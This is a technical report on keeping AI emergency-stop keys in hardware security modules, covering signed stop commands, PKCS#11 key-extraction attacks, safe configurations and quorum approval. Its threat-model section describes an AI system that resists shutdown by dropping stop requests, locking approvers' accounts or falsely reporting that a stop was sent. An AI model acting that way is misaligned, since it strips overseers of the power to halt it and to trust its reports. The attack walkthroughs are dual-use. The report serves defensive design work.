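# Hardware security modules holding emergency-stop keys: protections and known weaknesses

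## What a stop key is and what an HSM does with it

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally. Banks use HSMs to process card PINs, certificate authorities use them to sign certificates for secure websites, and software companies use them to sign programs. In each case, an application can use the key without holding a copy of it.

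An HSM could also guard a stop key, which is a key that authenticates orders to halt an AI system. A stop command is a message that orders a halt and carries a signature made with the stop key. The verifier is the component beside or inside the AI system that checks the command and carries it out. The command is signed because a mechanism that can shut down an expensive system is a target for attackers. Without some check, anyone who could reach the verifier over the network could halt the system.

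### Signed stop commands

A digital signature scheme uses two keys, generated as a pair. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key only checks them, so the owner can hand it to anyone. Cachin and Chandran (2008), in *A Secure Cryptographic Token Interface*, set out the standard definition as part of a design for an HSM's command set. In slightly simplified notation, with private key sk, public key pk and message m:

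- Signing computes σ = Sign(sk, m), where σ is the signature.
- Verification computes Verify(pk, m, σ), and the result is either "accept" or "reject".
- The scheme is correct if Verify(pk, m, Sign(sk, m)) = accept for every message and every key pair.
- The scheme is unforgeable if an attacker who holds only pk, and who may request signatures on as many messages as it likes, still has a negligible chance of producing a valid message and signature that the signer never issued. "Negligible" means that the chance eventually falls below 1/κ^c for every constant c, as the key length κ grows.

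The last condition rules out only forgeries, and a signature that the signer issued is not a forgery, however the attacker obtained it. An attacker who tricks the signer into signing "halt everything" has not broken the signature scheme, and every verifier will accept the signature.

A message authentication code is an older and simpler alternative to a signature, using one secret key to both make and check the tag on a message. It is fast, but each verifier needs a copy of the secret, or a secret of its own that the signer also holds. If all the verifiers share one key, anyone who extracts it from one verifier can issue stop commands to the rest. With signatures, a verifier holds only a public key, so taking it apart exposes no secret. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), a proposal for building an off-switch into AI chips, relies on this property.

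The public key still needs protection from replacement. An attacker who swaps it for their own can issue commands that the verifier accepts, and genuine commands will fail the check. Petrie would hardwire the public key into the chip's circuitry at manufacture, partly to rule out this kind of misconfiguration.

Verifiers also have to guard against replay. An attacker could record a genuine stop command in March and send it again in June. The signature would still be valid, so a verifier that checks only the signature would halt a system that nobody now wants halted. One remedy is a nonce, a random number that the verifier generates and accepts only once. Petrie's chips would use 128-bit nonces, and he puts the chance of a new one matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10^-25. Nonces have a drawback in an emergency, because the signer must first collect one from each verifier. A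 counter avoids that step. Each stop command carries a number, and a verifier rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted, so one signed message can serve every verifier at once.

Designers choose separately what the system does after the verifier accepts. It might end a process, cut the power, or slow the chips down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits for slowing the chips.

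### Inside the module

An HSM in a data centre is usually a flat box in a rack or a card that plugs into a server, though strictly speaking the HSM is the sealed module inside. Aumasson's *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* describes this module, drawing on seven years with three models at Taurus, a company that keeps cryptocurrency for banks. The module contains a processor with circuits that speed up cryptography, a random number generator, a minimal version of Linux, cryptographic libraries, and firmware that accepts only signed updates. An HSM is therefore a small computer and can have the same faults as other small computers.

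Four parts matter for a stop key.

The first is the protected boundary. Švenda's university lecture *Hardware Security Modules (HSM), PKCS#11* lists the usual physical measures: hard epoxy, a mesh of fine wires, sensors for light, temperature and supply voltage, and circuitry that erases the memory when a sensor trips. Deliberately erasing all the keys is called zeroization. The US standard for testing such modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels.

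The key store, inside the boundary, holds each key with attributes that determine which commands may use it. Software outside the boundary gets only a handle, an identifier for the key that is useless without the module. Many HSMs divide the store into partitions, or slots, so that several applications can share a device without sharing keys.

Everything that crosses the boundary goes through the command interface. An ordinary computer, called the host, sends the commands. Švenda sorts the commands into six groups: those that generate keys, load them, use them, export them in encrypted form, control access, and destroy secrets. PKCS#11 is the most widely used standard set.

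Cachin and Chandran describe two typical HSM roles, a restricted one for the application and an administrator's role with access to all the keys. Each role has its own login, and HSMs limit or slow down repeated login attempts. Švenda gives the usual target as less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone guessing for a minute will gain unauthorised access.

### One signing request, from host to signature

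With PKCS#11, the route from a decision to a signed stop command runs roughly as follows.

1. Software on the host composes the message, for example "halt cluster 7, command number 318".
2. The host opens a session with the right slot (the command is C_OpenSession) and logs in with a PIN (C_Login).
3. The host looks up the handle of the stop key and names the signature algorithm it wants (C_SignInit).
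4. The host sends the message, or a short digest of it, into the module (C_Sign).
5. The module checks that the session has logged in and that the key's attributes allow signing. It then loads the key into its cryptographic engine and computes the signature. Some set-ups keep the key outside in encrypted form, and in that case the module decrypts it first and erases the working copy afterwards.
6. The module returns the signature to the host. The private key has not moved.
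7. The host attaches the signature to the message and sends both to the verifiers.

The check in step 5 concerns permission to use the key. It does not touch the meaning of the message. If the host sends only a digest, the module has no message to examine, and even with the full text a standard module applies no test of whether a halt makes sense. Aumasson puts the consequence bluntly: whoever obtains the caller's credentials gets free use of the HSM, with no filtering of requests. The device has then become a signing oracle, meaning that an attacker can make it sign messages of the attacker's choice without learning the key. (Operators can add filtering, for instance by running their own approval rules inside the module, but this is extra work and many cloud services do not permit it.)

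Steps 1 and 7 happen outside the module. An HSM cannot initiate a stop command or detect whether one arrived.

### False stops and failed stops

This report uses an invented operator as its example. The operator runs AI systems behind 10,000 verifiers and keeps the stop key in three HSMs, each at a different site. Any one of the HSMs can sign a stop command, but the command needs approval from three of five named people, a rule known as a quorum.

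This operator can suffer a false stop, which is a halt that nobody with authority ordered, or a failed stop, which is a properly ordered halt that happens too late or not at all.

Keeping the stop key secret guards against false stops, because an attacker who has neither the key nor a way to misuse the HSM cannot produce a command that the verifiers will accept. Secrecy alone does not prevent a failed stop. Even if the key is perfectly safe, ten of 10,000 systems will keep running if one verifier in a thousand never receives the command. If three of the five approvers are on aeroplanes and cannot approve the stop, the command is never signed and all 10,000 systems keep running.

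The measures that protect secrecy often make failed stops more likely. Keeping fewer copies of the key leaves fewer places from which to sign. A larger quorum is harder to corrupt but also harder to assemble. A module that erases its keys when it detects tampering keeps them from a thief, but it can no longer sign a stop command. Replay protection can also block a genuine stop. If one site uses command number 41 in a drill and a second site, whose counter is out of date, issues number 41 in an emergency, the verifiers that took part in the drill will reject it.

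False stops can indirectly lead to failed stops. An operator that suffers several false stops may be tempted to disconnect the verifiers, and after that no stop will work. Keeping the key secret therefore seems to matter even to someone who worries only about failed stops.

All of this assumes that the verifier lets the system run until a stop command arrives. Petrie's design works the other way round. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each with an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip that it controls. Petrie's reason is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Such a licence is a form of lease, a short-lived signed permission to run, without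 whose renewal the AI system halts. Among the threats to the surrounding infrastructure, Petrie lists theft of the signing key, deletion of the key, and loss of the network. Their effects swap over between the two designs:

| What goes wrong | Verifier waits for a stop command | Verifier needs a lease |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies the signing key | False stops | Failed stop: the attacker can renew the lease at will |
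| Every copy of the key disappears | Failed stop | False stop, and a permanent one for Petrie's chips |
| The network between signer and verifiers goes down | Failed stop | False stop, once the current lease runs out |

Secrecy guards against false stops when the key signs stop commands. Keeping a lease-signing key secret instead keeps the stop enforceable, and losing that key halts everything.

### Who might attack, and what they want

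An outside attacker has network access but no credentials. The obvious goal for this attacker is a false stop, since halting 10,000 systems at once is large-scale sabotage and the threat of it could support extortion. The attacker could also block a stop by flooding or cutting the network, without any contact with the HSM.

Insiders already have some of the access. Švenda puts protection against trusted insiders first among the uses of HSMs and gives the bank PIN processor as the example. In the running example, the insiders are the five approvers, the HSM administrators, and the staff who can enter the three sites. Three corrupt approvers can order a false stop, and it also takes three to block a real one by refusing or not answering the phone.

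Someone who steals one of the three modules gains time and privacy to attack it with laboratory equipment. Every module holds the same stop key, so the key is only as secure as the least secure of the three sites.

The fourth case is a compromised host, where the attacker may be the AI system that the operator wants to stop. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK government's AI Security Institute, December 2026) described two OpenAI models that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

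The host that calls an HSM is an ordinary computer on a company network, so it is unsafe to assume that such a model cannot reach it. Cachin and Chandran's general reason for using HSMs is that they are easier to control than the hosts that call them, and Aumasson lists protecting keys when an attacker takes over a server as one of their purposes. If the module works as intended, an attacker in full control of the host still cannot copy the stop key. However, the attacker can do nearly everything else, including reading the PIN as the host sends it, submitting its own requests, and showing the approvers one message while sending the module another to sign.

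An AI system trying to keep running does not need a signature, though. It can drop the request in step 4 or the finished command in step 7, enter wrong PINs until the HSM locks the account (on models that do so), or falsely report to the operators that the stop went out. The HSM's central guarantee does not prevent any of these actions, because none of them requires access to the key. Such a system might also benefit from false stops if the same stop key governs the AI systems that monitor it.

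### Stop authority in law and in practice

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US Congress on July 23, 2026. The text Lieu posted would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Voluntary standards for shutdown would follow within 180 days of enactment.

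After an incident, the department could order a company to use any of these capabilities. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

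The bill sets no time limit for the halt itself. Its "as soon as practicable" requirement applies to preserving the model and its records, notifying users, and confirming that the company has carried out the order. The bill contains nothing about keys, signatures, HSMs or how a company should authenticate a shutdown instruction. A password-protected page with a button might satisfy the bill's wording, though the department's rules could require more.

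Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction is a reportable incident in its own right, which covers many failed stops, but forging an instruction is not listed separately. Under the closest provision, the department must consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its immediate background was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models, which came out of an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, so it probably would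 not have covered the breach.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) surveys companies' own controls for pausing or blocking AI systems. At OpenAI, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up risky actions and alert people. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for anything from a single request to a whole company account. Axios doesn't describe any of these as using a signed stop command.

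As of early December 2026, no AI developer or government appears to have publicly described an HSM-held stop key in use. Petrie recommends HSMs and a quorum for the keys that sign chip licences, but that is a proposal. The evidence on how HSMs hold up therefore comes from other fields, mainly certificate authorities, payments, code signing and cryptocurrency custody, and applying it to stop keys takes some inference. Attackers in those fields generally want the key or its signatures. Attackers who only want to prevent signatures from being made or delivered are much less familiar there.

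## Non-exportable keys and the commands that defeat them

Operators buy HSMs largely because the keys inside are non-exportable, meaning the device should never release them in readable form. In PKCS#11, a few of the key's yes-or-no attributes define this property. (Their full names begin with CKA_, so SENSITIVE is short for CKA_SENSITIVE.) Most of these attributes concern key wrapping, which means encrypting one key under another so that it can leave the device for backup or transfer.

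| Attribute | Effect when on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SENSITIVE | Nobody can read the key's value in the clear | Users can switch it on, never off |
| EXTRACTABLE | Users can wrap the key and take the encrypted copy away | Users can switch it off, never on |
| WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED | Only a wrapping key marked TRUSTED can wrap this key | Users can switch it on, never off |
| TRUSTED | The key can wrap keys that have WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED on | Only the security officer, PKCS#11's administrator, can switch it on |

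A key is non-exportable in the strict sense if SENSITIVE is on and EXTRACTABLE is off. An operator who wants wrapped backups might instead accept a looser version, with SENSITIVE, EXTRACTABLE and WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED all on. Each of these settings can be changed in only one direction, because otherwise malware that had stolen the application's PIN could switch the protection off.

Two further attributes, ALWAYS_SENSITIVE and NEVER_EXTRACTABLE, record the key's history. If an administrator wraps a key for transfer in January and turns EXTRACTABLE off in February, the key looks protected, but NEVER_EXTRACTABLE stays off and shows that a copy may exist.

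According to the PKCS #11 standard, a stolen PIN cannot compromise a sensitive key, because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". The sensitive attribute does stay set, but *On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) showed that the key itself can still leak.

### Reading, copying and misuse

The SENSITIVE attribute is meant to prevent anyone from reading a key, and turning EXTRACTABLE off is meant to prevent anyone from copying it. No attribute prevents someone who has logged in as a permitted user from misusing the key, so a non-exportable key is less protected than the term may suggest.

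Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, define HSM security as key secrecy alone and explicitly exclude misuse. They still think secrecy is worth a lot, and give the example of a certificate authority. If an intruder with temporary access signs rogue certificates, the authority can revoke them one by one. If the intruder leaves with the root key, the authority must revoke the root and every certificate ever signed with it. Continued misuse of the HSM also tends to be noticed eventually, whereas someone with a copy of the key can use it unobserved.

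The argument applies only partly to a stop key. Suppose an intruder controls the host for one night and the last genuine stop command was number 318. The intruder can sign commands 319 to 400 and keep them. Those commands still work after the operator cleans the host, because the verifiers accept any valid signature with a number above the last one they received.

The intruder could do more damage by signing a single stop command with the highest number the counter can hold. Verifiers that receive it will halt, store that number, and reject every genuine stop command from then on. To prevent this, verifiers could refuse large jumps in the number or use nonces, which an intruder cannot collect in advance. The fix belongs in the verifier because the HSM works correctly throughout the attack.

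Backups weaken the claim that nobody can copy a non-exportable key. The example operator has the same stop key in three HSMs, so at least two of them hold a copy. With EXTRACTABLE off, those copies were not made by PKCS#11 wrapping. Manufacturers and cloud providers have their own ways of replicating keys between modules, and Focardi and Luccio describe clusters that synchronise keys by mechanisms outside the standard. The key never appears in readable form, so the attributes are still accurate, but the protection is now only that the key cannot be copied to modules outside the group. Anyone who can enrol a fourth module can therefore copy the stop key without reading it.

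### Clulow's attack

Researchers had known since the early 1990s that a sequence of permitted commands could leak a key. Focardi and Luccio trace the first published case to Longley and Rigby, who did not name the device they studied. It later turned out to be an Eracom HSM used in the cash-machine network. Clulow found the same kind of flaw in PKCS#11, by then the industry's common interface.

The best-known version needs two keys. One is the target, say a stop key, which has SENSITIVE on but also has EXTRACTABLE on so that the operator can back it up. The other is a secret key K whose attributes let it both wrap keys and decrypt data. The attacker has logged in as an ordinary user and has handles for both keys, but doesn't know the value of either.

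1. The attacker requests a wrapped copy of the stop key under K. The module checks that K may wrap and that the stop key is extractable. Both are true, so it returns the ciphertext c = E(K, stop key). A nightly backup would look exactly like this.
2. The attacker submits c as ordinary data for decryption under K. The module checks that K may decrypt. It may, so the module returns D(K, c), which is the stop key in readable form.

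Each command passes its own check, and SENSITIVE is still on at the end. The decryption command handles the wrapped key c like any other string of bytes, because nothing in c marks the plaintext as a key and the module keeps no record linking the two requests. If no key on the device has both roles, an attacker may be able to generate one that does, or to switch on the missing role of an existing key.

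Clulow found several other ways to extract keys. At the time, the wrapping command accepted any public key, so an attacker could supply their own and unwrap the result outside the module. The standard also let users wrap a strong key under a weak one, so an attacker only had to break the weak key.

The two-command attack fails at step 1 if the stop key is strictly non-exportable, and Clulow notes that all the wrapping attacks need an exportable target. But PKCS#11 also has commands that derive a new key from an old one, and two of Clulow's attacks used these to recover keys with EXTRACTABLE off. In one, the attacker combines an unknown key with known patterns to make 2^16 variants and encrypts the same block of data under each. The attacker then guesses keys until one matches any of the variants. Against DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys, this cuts the average search to 2^39 guesses, which a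 machine built from a $1,000 circuit board could make in 22 hours.

Those numbers are from the DES era. The same attack takes 16 bits off the search for a modern 256-bit secret, which is still infeasible, and it doesn't apply to private signing keys. Still, the attack contradicted the standard's claim about unextractable keys, and it used a command that a stop key doesn't need.

### Why banning one pair of roles was not enough

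The obvious repair is to forbid any key from having both the wrapping and the decrypting role. Delaune, Kremer and Steel tested this and a series of further repairs in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (2008). They wrote the key-management commands as logical rules. Under the wrapping rule, for instance, an attacker with handles for two keys, one allowed to wrap and the other extractable, can obtain the second encrypted under the first. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of such a system, to search for any sequence of commands that would reveal a sensitive key to the attacker.

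The attacker started with one known key of their own and handles for two keys on the device. Each time the model checker found an attack, the researchers added a restriction or a feature and ran the checker again.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the standard's own rules | Clulow's attack: wrap the target, then decrypt it |
| No key may both wrap and decrypt | The attacker encrypts their own key as data, unwraps it into the device as a key, and wraps the target under it |
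| Also, no key may both encrypt and unwrap | The attacker wraps a key under itself and re-imports it, so that one copy can wrap and the other can decrypt |
| Also, no key may both wrap and unwrap | No attack found |
| The same restrictions, with public-key pairs added | The attacker encrypts their own key under a public key and unwraps it into the device |
| The same, with TRUSTED wrapping keys added | The attacker extracts the trusted wrapping key first, and uses it to get the target |
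| The same, with WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED also on for the trusted keys | No attack found |

A ban on using the same key for wrapping and decrypting works only if the key's roles are permanent. Checking for a conflict when someone switches a role on is not enough, because an attacker can use the wrapping role, switch it off, and then switch decryption on.

The attacks kept returning because PKCS#11 attaches roles to handles, and one key can have several handles. A wrapped key leaves the device without its attributes. Whoever unwraps it chooses new ones, and can unwrap it twice with different choices. Focardi and Luccio add that the copies may sit on separate devices that share a wrapping key. An attacker could then wrap the example operator's stop key at one site and decrypt it at another. Neither module would hold a key in conflicting roles, so no check inside a single module could catch this.

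The two clean results cover only a simplified model. Delaune and colleagues used a small number of keys and handles, left out the signing and derivation commands, and treated encryption as perfect. When they modelled the block-by-block encryption of older ciphers, in a separate configuration without trusted keys, two of Clulow's other attacks reappeared.

### What happened on real devices

Manufacturers knew about some of these flaws and added their own restrictions, so a flaw in the standard may not exist in every product. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and colleagues (2010) tested 17 commercial tokens with their program, Tookan. It sends test commands to a device to learn which ones it supports, builds a model of that device, searches the model for attacks, and runs any it finds on the device itself. Nine tokens were vulnerable, and the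 other eight had severely restricted functions.

According to the project page kept by secgroup, the security group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, every device that allowed users to wrap sensitive keys was open to attack. The devices that resisted did so by leaving that function out. Several tokens had a cruder flaw than any Clulow described, because they returned the value of a sensitive key on request. This was the first attack that Tookan found on six of the 20 devices and programs in the page's running table.

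Nearly all of those products were USB sticks and smart cards, many of them now old, so the results provide little evidence about how often current data-centre HSMs fail. The running table does include a software simulator of an Eracom HSM, which was vulnerable to wrap-then-decrypt. The results still support the general point that setting an attribute does not guarantee that the firmware enforces it, so somebody has to test whether it does.

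An attacker who wants to prevent an emergency stop may not need to extract the key. Applications often find a key by its label, a short piece of text that the PKCS#11 standard does not protect. In *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11*, Falcone and Focardi (2010) describe an attacker who logs in, gives their own key the same label as the victim's, and deletes the original. The application then uses the attacker's key without any error. Falcone and Focardi carried out this attack on several USB tokens.

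They worried that users would encrypt secrets under a key the attacker knew. With a stop key, the more likely damage is a failed stop. The host would look up the label, the module would produce a valid signature with the wrong key, and all 10,000 verifiers would reject it. The stop key would still be secret, but the operator might discover the problem only during the emergency. If the attacker swapped the keys before anyone installed the public key in the verifiers, the operator could install the attacker's public key instead, giving the attacker full authority to issue stops.

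Biehl and Künnemann (2024), in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, extended a protocol-checking tool to turn each attack it finds into a working program. One of their three test cases was the YubiHSM2, a small modern HSM with a different command set. Its designers avoided the basic PKCS#11 mistake. A wrapped key carries its permissions under a cryptographic check that reveals any change, and the device's decryption command will not open a wrapped key.

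Biehl and Künnemann nevertheless extracted a key in all seven configurations they tried. Most searches took about a second, and the slowest took 40 seconds. They built each configuration to be vulnerable and assumed that the attacker already knew a wrapping key, so the result isn't a failure rate. The study illustrates how much an attacker can do with that one key. If the known wrapping key could export, the attacker exported the target key and decrypted it outside the device. If it could only import, the attacker forged a wrapped key with wider permissions, imported it, and used it to export the target. An operator who keeps a printed copy of the backup key in a safe therefore relies on the safe as much as on the HSM.

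### Configurations with proofs

An HSM can still be configured safely. Several configurations come with proofs that keys stay secret under fairly concrete conditions.

Focardi and Luccio wanted one that leaves the standard command set untouched, because cloud customers generally cannot remove commands from the provider's device. They divide the HSM's accounts into three kinds. Normal users are the accounts that applications log in with, and the attacker may control all of them. Key managers create the wrapping keys. The security officer marks those keys as TRUSTED. Five rules follow, lightly paraphrased here:

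1. Every sensitive key has either WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED on or EXTRACTABLE off from the moment of its creation.
2. The security officer marks a key as TRUSTED only if a key manager generated it for that purpose.
3. Such a key may wrap and unwrap other keys, and may never encrypt or decrypt data.
4. It has EXTRACTABLE off from the start, so nobody can wrap it in turn.
5. The module generates it afresh. Nobody imports one from outside.

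Each rule removes a known weakness. The ban on decryption stops Clulow's two-command attack. Requiring freshly generated wrapping keys excludes any that the attacker already knows, and the ban on wrapping a trusted key prevents anyone from re-importing it with a second set of roles. A proof in Tamarin, an automated prover, shows that no sensitive key leaks to normal users, for any number of users, keys and sessions.

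The proof assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow the rules and keep their credentials away from production machines. It also assumes that the HSM lets other users work with a key but lets only the key's owner change its attributes. PKCS#11 doesn't require this, but Amazon's AWS CloudHSM offers it through a key-sharing command. A trusted key can never be wrapped under another key, so the rules don't allow a hierarchy of wrapping keys. The model covers symmetric encryption and wrapping, but not signing, key derivation, or memory-corruption flaws in the code that handles the commands.

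A stop key that is never exported by wrapping doesn't need most of these rules. Setting EXTRACTABLE to off is enough to satisfy the first rule, and the proof covers such keys. The other four rules matter if the operator insists on wrapped backups.

Stanley-Oakes (2018), in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*, proved that a more restrictive configuration meets a standard stronger than key secrecy. The standard requires encrypting and signing through the HSM to be as safe as using each algorithm on its own, even if some keys leak. An earlier configuration from Bortolozzo and colleagues fails this standard, although Tookan had found no attack on it. An attacker could encrypt their own key as if it were data and then unwrap the result into the device. No honest key leaks, but honest users may rely on a key that the attacker knows.

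His configuration therefore forbids encrypting a secret key as data. It also forbids wrapping with public keys, because anyone can encrypt under a public key and the module cannot check where the result came from. All imported secret keys get the same fixed set of roles, whatever the importer requests.

Stanley-Oakes concludes that, without further assumptions, there is no safe way to move message authentication keys, the single-secret alternative to signature keys, between devices through PKCS#11. An attacker can generate an encryption key, wrap it, and unwrap it as an authentication key, and two algorithms that are each secure alone can be completely insecure when they share a key. He therefore excludes authentication keys from his configuration but allows signature keys, even exportable ones. This gives an operator with three sites another reason to prefer signatures for a stop key.

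The second is the size of the safety margin. If an attacker's advantage against the wrapping cipher's secrecy is at most ε₁, against its integrity ε₂, against public-key encryption ε₃ and against the signature scheme ε₄, then the advantage against the whole device is at most

n × [(8n² + 4n + 1)ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄],

where n is the number of keys. With 10 keys, the multiplier on ε₁ is 8,410. With 1,000 keys it is about 8 billion. This is a limit of the proof, and nobody has shown that real attacks get easier at that rate, but it mildly favours giving the stop key a module or partition with very little else in it.

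Stanley-Oakes also examined Caml Crush, a program that sits in front of an HSM and filters out dangerous commands. One of its two rule sets protected the attributes of wrapped keys with a secret stored in plain text in the filter's configuration file. The other had the mix-up between encryption and authentication keys. Adding one useful feature to a sensible published configuration had removed its security guarantee. An operator who adapts a proved configuration can make the same mistake without noticing.

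### Forgery without the key

All of these proofs are about protecting the key, and they assume that an attacker who loses access to the HSM can no longer sign. That assumption is false for one way of using RSA, a widely used signature algorithm.

An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a large number n that is the product of two secret primes. The private key is another exponent, d. The raw signature on a number m is s = m^d mod n (the remainder after dividing m^d by n). A verifier checks that s^e mod n = m, so the signature is the e-th root of m modulo n.

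An attacker who has the raw RSA signatures on a and b can multiply them modulo n to get the signature on ab. With the toy key n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 7 is 28. Their product is 812, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. The attacker therefore has the correct signature on 14, which is 20, without asking the signer to sign 14.

Real systems avoid this by padding. They hash the message, then combine the hash with extra bytes in a prescribed format to make a number as long as n. The product of two padded numbers is almost never a padded number itself.

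A signer that accepts raw numbers is still a signing oracle, with an algebraic structure that an attacker can use. A 2007 analysis showed that after collecting enough signatures on numbers of its choosing, an attacker can compute the e-th root of any number without further contact with the signer. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, September 2026) reported that researchers had carried out this attack against a 1,024-bit key, without recovering the private key. The computation took 1,380 core-years over more than five months, equivalent to roughly 3,000 processor cores running throughout.

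If the signer is an HSM, the stop key remains inside it with SENSITIVE on and EXTRACTABLE off. The attacker can still sign "halt everything" at any time, even after their access is cut off.

Schneier stresses the limits. The attack works only on signatures without padding, which is not how people generally use RSA, and it is only somewhat faster than factoring n. Key length matters a great deal. The 2007 analysis puts the cost at roughly

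exp(c × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)), with c = (32/9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.53.

The standard method of factoring follows the same formula, with c ≈ 1.92. Going from a 1,024-bit to a 2,048-bit key raises the exponent from about 47.7 to 64.3, which multiplies the work by about 16 million, from 1,380 core-years to some 22 billion. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the formula ignores corrections that matter at any fixed key size, and better methods would lower it.

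Padding protects a stop key only if the module does the padding itself. PKCS#11 includes a raw RSA mechanism, and some applications pad the message on the host and then request only the raw operation. Every legitimate signature is then properly padded and every verifier checks the padding, but malware on the host can submit any number to the module. The finished attack yields roots of arbitrary numbers, including correctly padded ones, which the verifiers would accept. Clulow warned about raw RSA in 2003, though for a different reason.

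Collecting the signatures takes time, and a stop key signs so rarely that the attack should be easier to detect and to slow down. If the attacker needs 2^32 signatures, about 4.3 billion, one HSM signing 1,000 times a second would take about 50 days, and the example operator's three HSMs together would take about 17. The extra load might go unnoticed on a busy payment system. A stop key should sign a few times a year, perhaps monthly if the operator holds drills, so it should produce only one or two signatures in those 50 days. An alarm set to go off at the tenth signature in a day would sound after a hundredth of a second. If the module allowed only one signature a minute, collecting 2^32 would take about 8,200 years.

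(Keys that sign leases are worse off. If 10,000 verifiers each renew once a minute, the key legitimately produces 2^32 signatures in about ten months, and an attacker's requests are much easier to hide among them.)

A limit on signatures can cause failed stops, though. If the module allows ten signatures a day and then refuses, an attacker on the host can use up all ten each morning. It seems better to slow the requests and raise an alarm than to refuse them. The count should also come from the module's own log, since an attacker who controls the host can falsify the host's records.

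### Settings for a key that only signs

Most of the attacks above work only if the target key, or another key the attacker can use, is allowed to do more than sign. A stop key only needs to sign, so it is easier to configure than most keys in an HSM. A reasonable set of PKCS#11 attributes would be the following.

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| SENSITIVE on and EXTRACTABLE off, from generation inside the module | Blocks reading and wrapping, and leaves NEVER_EXTRACTABLE on as evidence |
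| SIGN on; DECRYPT, UNWRAP and DERIVE off | Removes the commands that the known attacks combine. With raw RSA, decrypting a number is also the same calculation as signing it |
| ALLOWED_MECHANISMS limited to one padded signature scheme | Prevents use as a raw RSA oracle |
| MODIFIABLE and COPYABLE off | Prevents later changes of role. Clulow found that copying a read-only key could produce a version that the attacker could alter |
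| DESTROYABLE off | Prevents an attacker on the host from deleting the key and so causing a failed stop |

Not every HSM supports all of these attributes, so a buyer would have to ask. The raw-signing problem applies only to RSA keys, but restricting the mechanism has no downside for other keys.

Separate accounts should own the stop key and sign with it. Focardi and Luccio use this separation for wrapping keys, and it suits a stop key equally well. A key manager generates the stop key and shares it with a signing account, and the host has credentials only for the signing account. Malware on the host can then sign with the stop key, but it cannot relabel the key or change its roles. It could still plant a decoy under the same label if the signing account can create or import keys, so that account should have neither permission. The host should also check each new signature against the public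 key that the verifiers hold, which would reveal a swapped key during a drill.

Backing up a non-exportable key is still difficult. The operator can rely on the manufacturer's replication between modules, but then has to guard the power to enrol new modules as closely as the key. Alternatively, each of the three sites can generate its own stop key, and the verifiers can accept a valid signature from any of them. No key would ever leave the module that made it, and the loss of one site would leave two working keys. The verifiers would need all three public keys from the beginning, which is a real constraint if the keys are wired into a chip, as in Petrie's design. A thief who got a working module could still order false stops until the verifiers dropped that site's public key.

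Whichever option the operator chooses, someone should generate a test key with exactly the stop key's settings and try every forbidden operation on it: reading it, wrapping it, decrypting with it, signing a raw number with it, copying it and deleting it. Tookan extracted sensitive keys from tokens that had the right attributes set, and this test would have exposed those tokens in a few minutes.

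## Quorum approval: what the module enforces

Key attributes do not prevent malware on the host from getting a stop command signed. The usual remedy is a quorum, such as the example operator's three-of-five rule. Vendors and engineers use the word for four different mechanisms:

- Secret sharing splits a secret into n pieces, any k of which can rebuild it.
- An unlocking quorum requires k of n people to present smart cards or similar tokens before an application can log in to the module.
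- Per-operation approval means that the module checks k signed approvals each time somebody asks it to use the key.
- Threshold signing spreads the key over n devices, and any k of them can produce a signature together. No device ever holds the whole key.

A data sheet that promises "3-of-5 control" could mean any of these, and they stop different attackers.

### Splitting a secret into shares

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. To split a secret s so that any three of five people can recover it, a dealer picks random numbers a and b, forms the polynomial f(x) = s + ax + bx², and gives person number i the value f(i). The secret is f(0). All the arithmetic is modulo a prime.

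With the prime 17, the secret 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the five shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The first three people recover the secret with the formula

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7.

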